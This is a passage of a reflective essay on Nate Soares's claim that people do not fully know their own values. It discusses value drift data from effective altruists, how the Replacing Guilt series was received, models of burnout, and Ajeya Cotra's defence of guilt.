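One problem is deciding what counts as an ideal version of yourself. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his mind with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that mean nothing to the present Joe, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. He may have seen something precious, or he may have become so alien that his values no longer have any authority over the present Joe. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns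 altruists into egoists. You might expect the book to brainwash you, but after reading it you would think you had learned something.

You could choose the method of reflection that you now trust, but you may be torn between methods, and you would have nothing to check your choice against. You could ask which method your ideal self would choose, but you need a method to find out who that is. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting procedure to decide which voting procedure is best.

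Soares thinks some choices would be mistakes even though he doesn't fully know his own values. For example, it would be a mistake to spend his life eating bricks, because none of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants that. Where these ideal selves disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks he has to choose which to follow.

Carlsmith's doubts also affect the value of reflection in the worked example. The figure of 1.0 depends on the assumption that one account was right all along and that reflection would reveal it. If reflection can change what you care about, you may lose something by your present standards. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people who are unsure of their values mostly stand to gain from reflection, while those with firm convictions risk something they think is worth fighting for.

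Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, asks how anyone could create new values in themselves. If the new value follows from values they already have, they are only working out who they already were. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to them. Callard answers that a person can be guided by the self they are trying to become. Someone learning to love music, for example, practices listening because she suspects there is more to hear. She can only partly understand her reason now, and she judges her efforts by the standards of the music lover she hopes to become.

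On this view, a person who can't say what they are fighting for may be partway through acquiring a value, and they won't find it fully formed by looking inward. Acquiring it also takes work, since, as Callard points out, concluding that you ought to value something is not the same as valuing it. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found a gap of this kind among professors in five American states. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, about the same as the 38% of all the professors who said so.

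Callard explains how someone can work towards a value they don't yet have, but not how they can tell whether it is worth having. Approving of the change afterwards doesn't show that it was, because the altruist who reads the novel and becomes an egoist will also approve of the person they have become.

### Learning or drifting

Value drift is a change in what someone cares about that their earlier self would not have endorsed. By that definition, Soares's theist may have drifted even if they lost their faith for excellent reasons. Knowing what caused a change helps to tell whether it was learning. Carlsmith describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. He also considers whether a persuader could have convinced you of anything at all, which would be a reason for suspicion. But he notes that attachment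 to a hometown works in much the same way, since people would have loved another town if they had grown up there.

Effective altruists have tried to measure how many of them drift from their values. Joey (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, followed up on 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. He judged the commitment of 16 to be comparable to giving away half their income, and 9 of them were still at that level after five years. Of the 22 whose commitment was closer to giving 10%, 8 remained. Most of those he spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

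Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reviewed six estimates and found lower rates of drift among the most involved people. About 2 of Joey's 16 most committed people had dropped out, and most of the others who cut back had moved to the 10% level. Of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014, about 10 had left six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd's own estimates of how many people would reduce their involvement over five years ranged from 10% for enthusiasts with close ties to the community to 40% for people who had pledged to donate but did little else. He wrote before the movement had gone through a major scandal, which he thought might make the figures too low.

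These figures show how many people left or did less, which is a poor measure of how many changed their values. Todd deliberately didn't judge whether people had left for good reasons, so someone who found a flaw in the movement's arguments counts the same as someone who lost interest. A parent who replied to Joey complained that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact. She suggested that many apparent drifters still have the same values but find them harder to act on. Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, and most reported no significant drift. Those who did often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout.

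People who stay may have drifted too. Todd guessed that the strongest influence on whether people stay is how many of their friends and colleagues belong to the movement. If so, some stay to be with those people and would have stayed in a different movement for the same reason.

Joey recommended that people commit in advance, for example by automating their donations or choosing qualifications of little use outside charitable work. This protects a person's present values against temptation, but makes it harder to act on a good reason to change, and Soares wants people to be able to change course at once. Some commitments are a reasonable compromise. Money in a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, can't later be spent on a bigger house, but the donor can still change their mind about which charity gets it.

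## How effective altruists and AI-safety workers received it

Effective altruists and people working on AI safety have recommended *Replacing Guilt*, the series that includes this essay, for years, but few have written about the essay itself. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists the series as core reading, alongside Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. The series has also become a book and an audiobook.

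People in AI safety have recommended the essay as a way of coping. Scammell and DivineMango's *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022) collects resources for people distressed by the thought that nobody may manage to make advanced AI act on human values. In their April 2023 update, they call the essay's series foundational, say it has helped many members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and recommend it to any reader. They quote a passage about a future filled with "whatever it is we're fighting for", which leaves the goal as open as the essay does. They don't say how they know the series helped people, and they warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another.

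Praise for the series isn't necessarily praise for this essay. Ball (2022), in *stomp out guilt and purpose of blog*, recommended the series to his readers while admitting he had only scratched the surface of it. Some of its most enthusiastic readers also felt little guilt themselves. Akash, in *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, reported being happy, energetic and not much troubled by guilt, but thought nearly everyone Akash knew should try the series for five minutes and at least a fifth should keep going. Another reader, who summarized the audiobook on LessWrong, also reported no chronic guilt. Their praise shows that the advice appeals to people who are already coping well. It is weaker evidence that the advice appeals to the people Soares was writing for, and anyone who found the series useless had little reason to finish it and write a summary.

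### What readers took from the essay

The EA Forum's copy of Soares's essay shows no comments. This is only weak evidence of indifference, since people could also read the essay on his blog or in the book. Stronger evidence comes from *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list*, in which Akash ranked the posts by how helpful or insightful they were. Akash quoted from the top ten, and none of the quotations is from this essay. One is from the "new homunculus" exercise, in which readers are supposed to work out what they are fighting for. The exercise is compatible with the essay, because people can learn more about their values without learning everything about them. But a reader who knows only the exercise may expect it to give a complete answer.

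Akash summarized the essay in two sentences, writing that it is very hard to know what we care about, but that sometimes the world is so bad that we don't need to, because there are "obvious atrocities" to prevent. This captures the practical advice but leaves out Soares's reasons for thinking that people don't know their values and his prediction that their goals will shift. It also helps only with atrocities that are obvious, and extinction may not obviously be one to someone who gives much weight to suffering. But Akash presented the summaries as personal notes on what to take away from each post, so these omissions are hardly errors.

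A reviewer on LessWrong liked the essay and chose it as one of three chapters that stood out in the first part of the book. The reviewer took its main idea to be that you don't get to know exactly what you're fighting for, and don't have to.

Soares says both that people can't fully know their values and that they don't need to before they act, but these are different claims. Someone who knew her values perfectly still wouldn't need that knowledge to pull a child out of a river, while someone choosing between two irreversible futures might badly need it and be unable to get it. Soares also makes the second claim only for now, because the world is in such bad shape. The reviewer quoted his "Not yet, anyway" but left out this reason.

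Treating the essay as reassurance changes who it is for. The reviewer thought that some people who believe they know what they're fighting for end up overthinking, and could simply choose a direction as best they can. Soares was more worried about people who have settled on utilitarianism or a religion and think the question is closed. They already have a direction, so telling them they don't need to know more gives them no reason to doubt it. Reassurance is more useful to someone who can't start work without a complete theory of what matters. This reading may have appealed to the reviewer because they valued the whole series for its reminders of what people are "allowed to" care about.

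The reader who summarized the audiobook took Soares to assume that only the goals people have affirmed for themselves have value. Soares encourages this interpretation when he says he cares about everyone partly by choice. But in this essay he denies that a person's morality is whatever they say it is, so someone can affirm a goal and be mistaken about whether they care about it. The reader also granted that this kind of self-knowledge is "hard to come by", which makes sense only if there is more to know than what a person has affirmed.

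### Burnout and neglected values

Other effective altruists arrived at a similar idea by thinking about burnout. In *My Model Of EA Burnout*, Logan (2023) claims that burnout usually comes from spending a long time serving the values you think you should have while neglecting the ones you actually have. Logan doesn't cite Soares, but guesses that someone else had probably made most of the post's points before.

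Logan imagines someone with eleven values, including novelty, beauty, comfort, the well-being of others and a long life. This person learns that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might soon kill everyone. They reason that none of their values could be satisfied after such a catastrophe, so they need a new strategy. Over time, they come to believe they should value things like impact and collaboration, and they change their career, friends and hobbies to match. They give up designing computer games, which offered novelty and excitement but did little to save the world. They become less and less able to do anything, because hardly anything in their new life motivates them.

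The person in this example is right that preventing a catastrophe is a means to everything else they care about. Their mistake is to expect a means to motivate them as much as the things it protects. This is a problem for Soares's practical advice, because it suggests that someone can know which direction to work in and still stop working if they are wrong about what motivates them.

However, Logan uses the word "values" for whatever drives a person to act, while Soares means what they care about for its own sake. These can differ, since a tired person may crave comfort without thinking it matters much. Such a person could burn out by ignoring the craving even if they were right about their values in Soares's sense, so burnout alone doesn't show that someone has misjudged what they care about.

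Logan's advice begins with "First, know who you are". A commenter objected that people often have limited access to their true values, and that missing one or two can cause trouble even when the rest are right. Trying harder to introspect may only produce invented answers. The objection is close to Soares's own view, and the choice blindness experiments give it some support.

Logan had experienced the difficulty personally, having always claimed to value independence deeply and even learned to butcher a deer after being upset at not knowing how. Then a book about autism led Logan to consider that independence might have been a way of hiding a disability. In one of the book's exercises, readers recall five moments when they felt fully alive and consider why those moments stayed with them. It wasn't obvious to Logan that independence was central to any of the five. The exercise is useful because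 particular events are harder to fit to a flattering self-image than general statements are. But it probably favors exciting values over quiet ones, since someone could care about honesty all their life without feeling especially alive while telling the truth.

Another commenter contrasted two imaginary people who reorganize their lives around impact. Alice suppresses her love of creativity and beauty because she thinks she is supposed to care only about impact, and she burns out. Bob realizes that he values helping others most, and he feels more motivated than ever. The commenter suspected that many effective altruists can't tell their core values from their biases, and that social pressure leads too many to think they are like Bob. At the start, Alice and Bob might sincerely describe their values in the same way, and it might take years to find out who was right.

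An organizer who had helped build the movement's conferences described a collapse much like Alice's. He had read that about $800 could save a child's life, and concluded that watching a movie instead of raising money made him a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, gave up art, old friends and the hope of becoming a father, and eventually lost the will to live.

He began to recover when he asked where his obligation came from and found no source outside himself. He then asked whether he would still want to rescue a drowning child if nothing he did could make him a bad person. He would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered his Twitter poll said they would too, though few people would admit that they wouldn't. He had also tried to give up his purpose and couldn't. So he did care about helping people, but he had been wrong to treat everything else he loved as a means to it.

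In other cases, burnout may have little to do with mistaken values. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes it mainly to a lack of hope, since people are miserable when they don't expect their work to succeed and think they will die if it fails. Even someone who knew their values perfectly could burn out that way. A commenter on Logan's post blamed a mismatch between how responsible people feel and how much power they have, and Logan then added a note that the model was incomplete. Another commenter had seen no difference between burnout among effective altruists and among other office workers.

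A recent survey shows how common these difficulties are, but it can't establish their causes. Rodriguez (2026) discussed it with Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the world's most pressing problems. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and got about 60 to 110 answers to each question. Of those who answered, 59% reported some experience of burnout, 56% reported guilt, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, and the survey probably missed those who had already burned out and left.

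Greenberg's own philosophy, which he calls "valuism", is to identify what you value for its own sake, act effectively to create it, and balance your values without subordinating them all to one moral goal. When two values conflict, he suggests changing the details of small thought experiments until the balance becomes clearer. Someone torn between work and family could imagine missing one dinner, then a birthday, then a year of a child's life. These cases are close enough to ordinary experience to avoid the usual objection to far-fetched examples. But people can use this method to weigh only the values they have already noticed.

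Rodriguez gave an example of noticing one of her own motives late. She had told herself that she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but on reflection she realized that she also wanted people to admire her for it. She had misdescribed her own motives, as Soares expects people to do.

### A defense of guilt

Effective altruists still discuss guilt. In early 2026, members of the EA Forum published posts with titles such as *Guilt that doesn't track performance*. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, defends guilt in *The missing mood about EA guilt*. She doesn't mention Soares, but she criticizes a view he shares with many people in the Bay Area, that guilt is a bad way to motivate yourself.

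Cotra accepts that some people hinder themselves by constantly picking over their faults. But she does her own work out of a sense of moral obligation, and believes that without it she would have chosen a much easier life. She also points out that nearly everyone wants people to feel guilty about hitting their children or stealing from their customers. She argues that people who do such things need to start doing the right thing, and don't need exercises to uncover their "true values".

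Soares answers elsewhere in the series that people who give up guilt still have their reasons for not doing terrible things. That is plausible for someone who cares about other people, but it gives no protection against someone who doesn't. Soares also never uses uncertainty about your own values to excuse cruelty, and it would be a poor excuse.

Cotra thinks advice against guilt often hides a moral disagreement. She imagines a Catholic priest who feels guilty about his lust for a stranger. An atheist friend could support him in keeping his vows, or tell him that Catholicism is false and he should leave the priesthood. Cotra finds it ridiculous to suggest instead that he listen with an open mind to the part of him that wants sex and the part that wants to abstain.

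The comparison with a priest is strongest for moral realists. The priest's vows depend on whether God exists, and he can't settle that by examining his feelings. If Soares is right that mattering is a property of people, an effective altruist's sense of obligation doesn't depend on any comparable fact, and asking what they care about is a sensible way to test it. Cotra says she is an anti-realist too, but she still maintains that some people are doing the wrong thing, and admits she doesn't fully understand how to reconcile the two views.

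She largely agrees with Soares's main point. She suspects that the wisest version of most effective altruists would, on further reflection, think quite differently about some fundamental moral questions, though she expects guilt would have a place in their new views. It is coherent to feel guilty about breaking a standard you may later revise, because it is still the best one you have. But the guilt should probably depend on how likely you are to keep the standard. Hitting a child is wrong on almost any account of what matters, while taking Saturday off is wrong only on a demanding view that you may one day give up.
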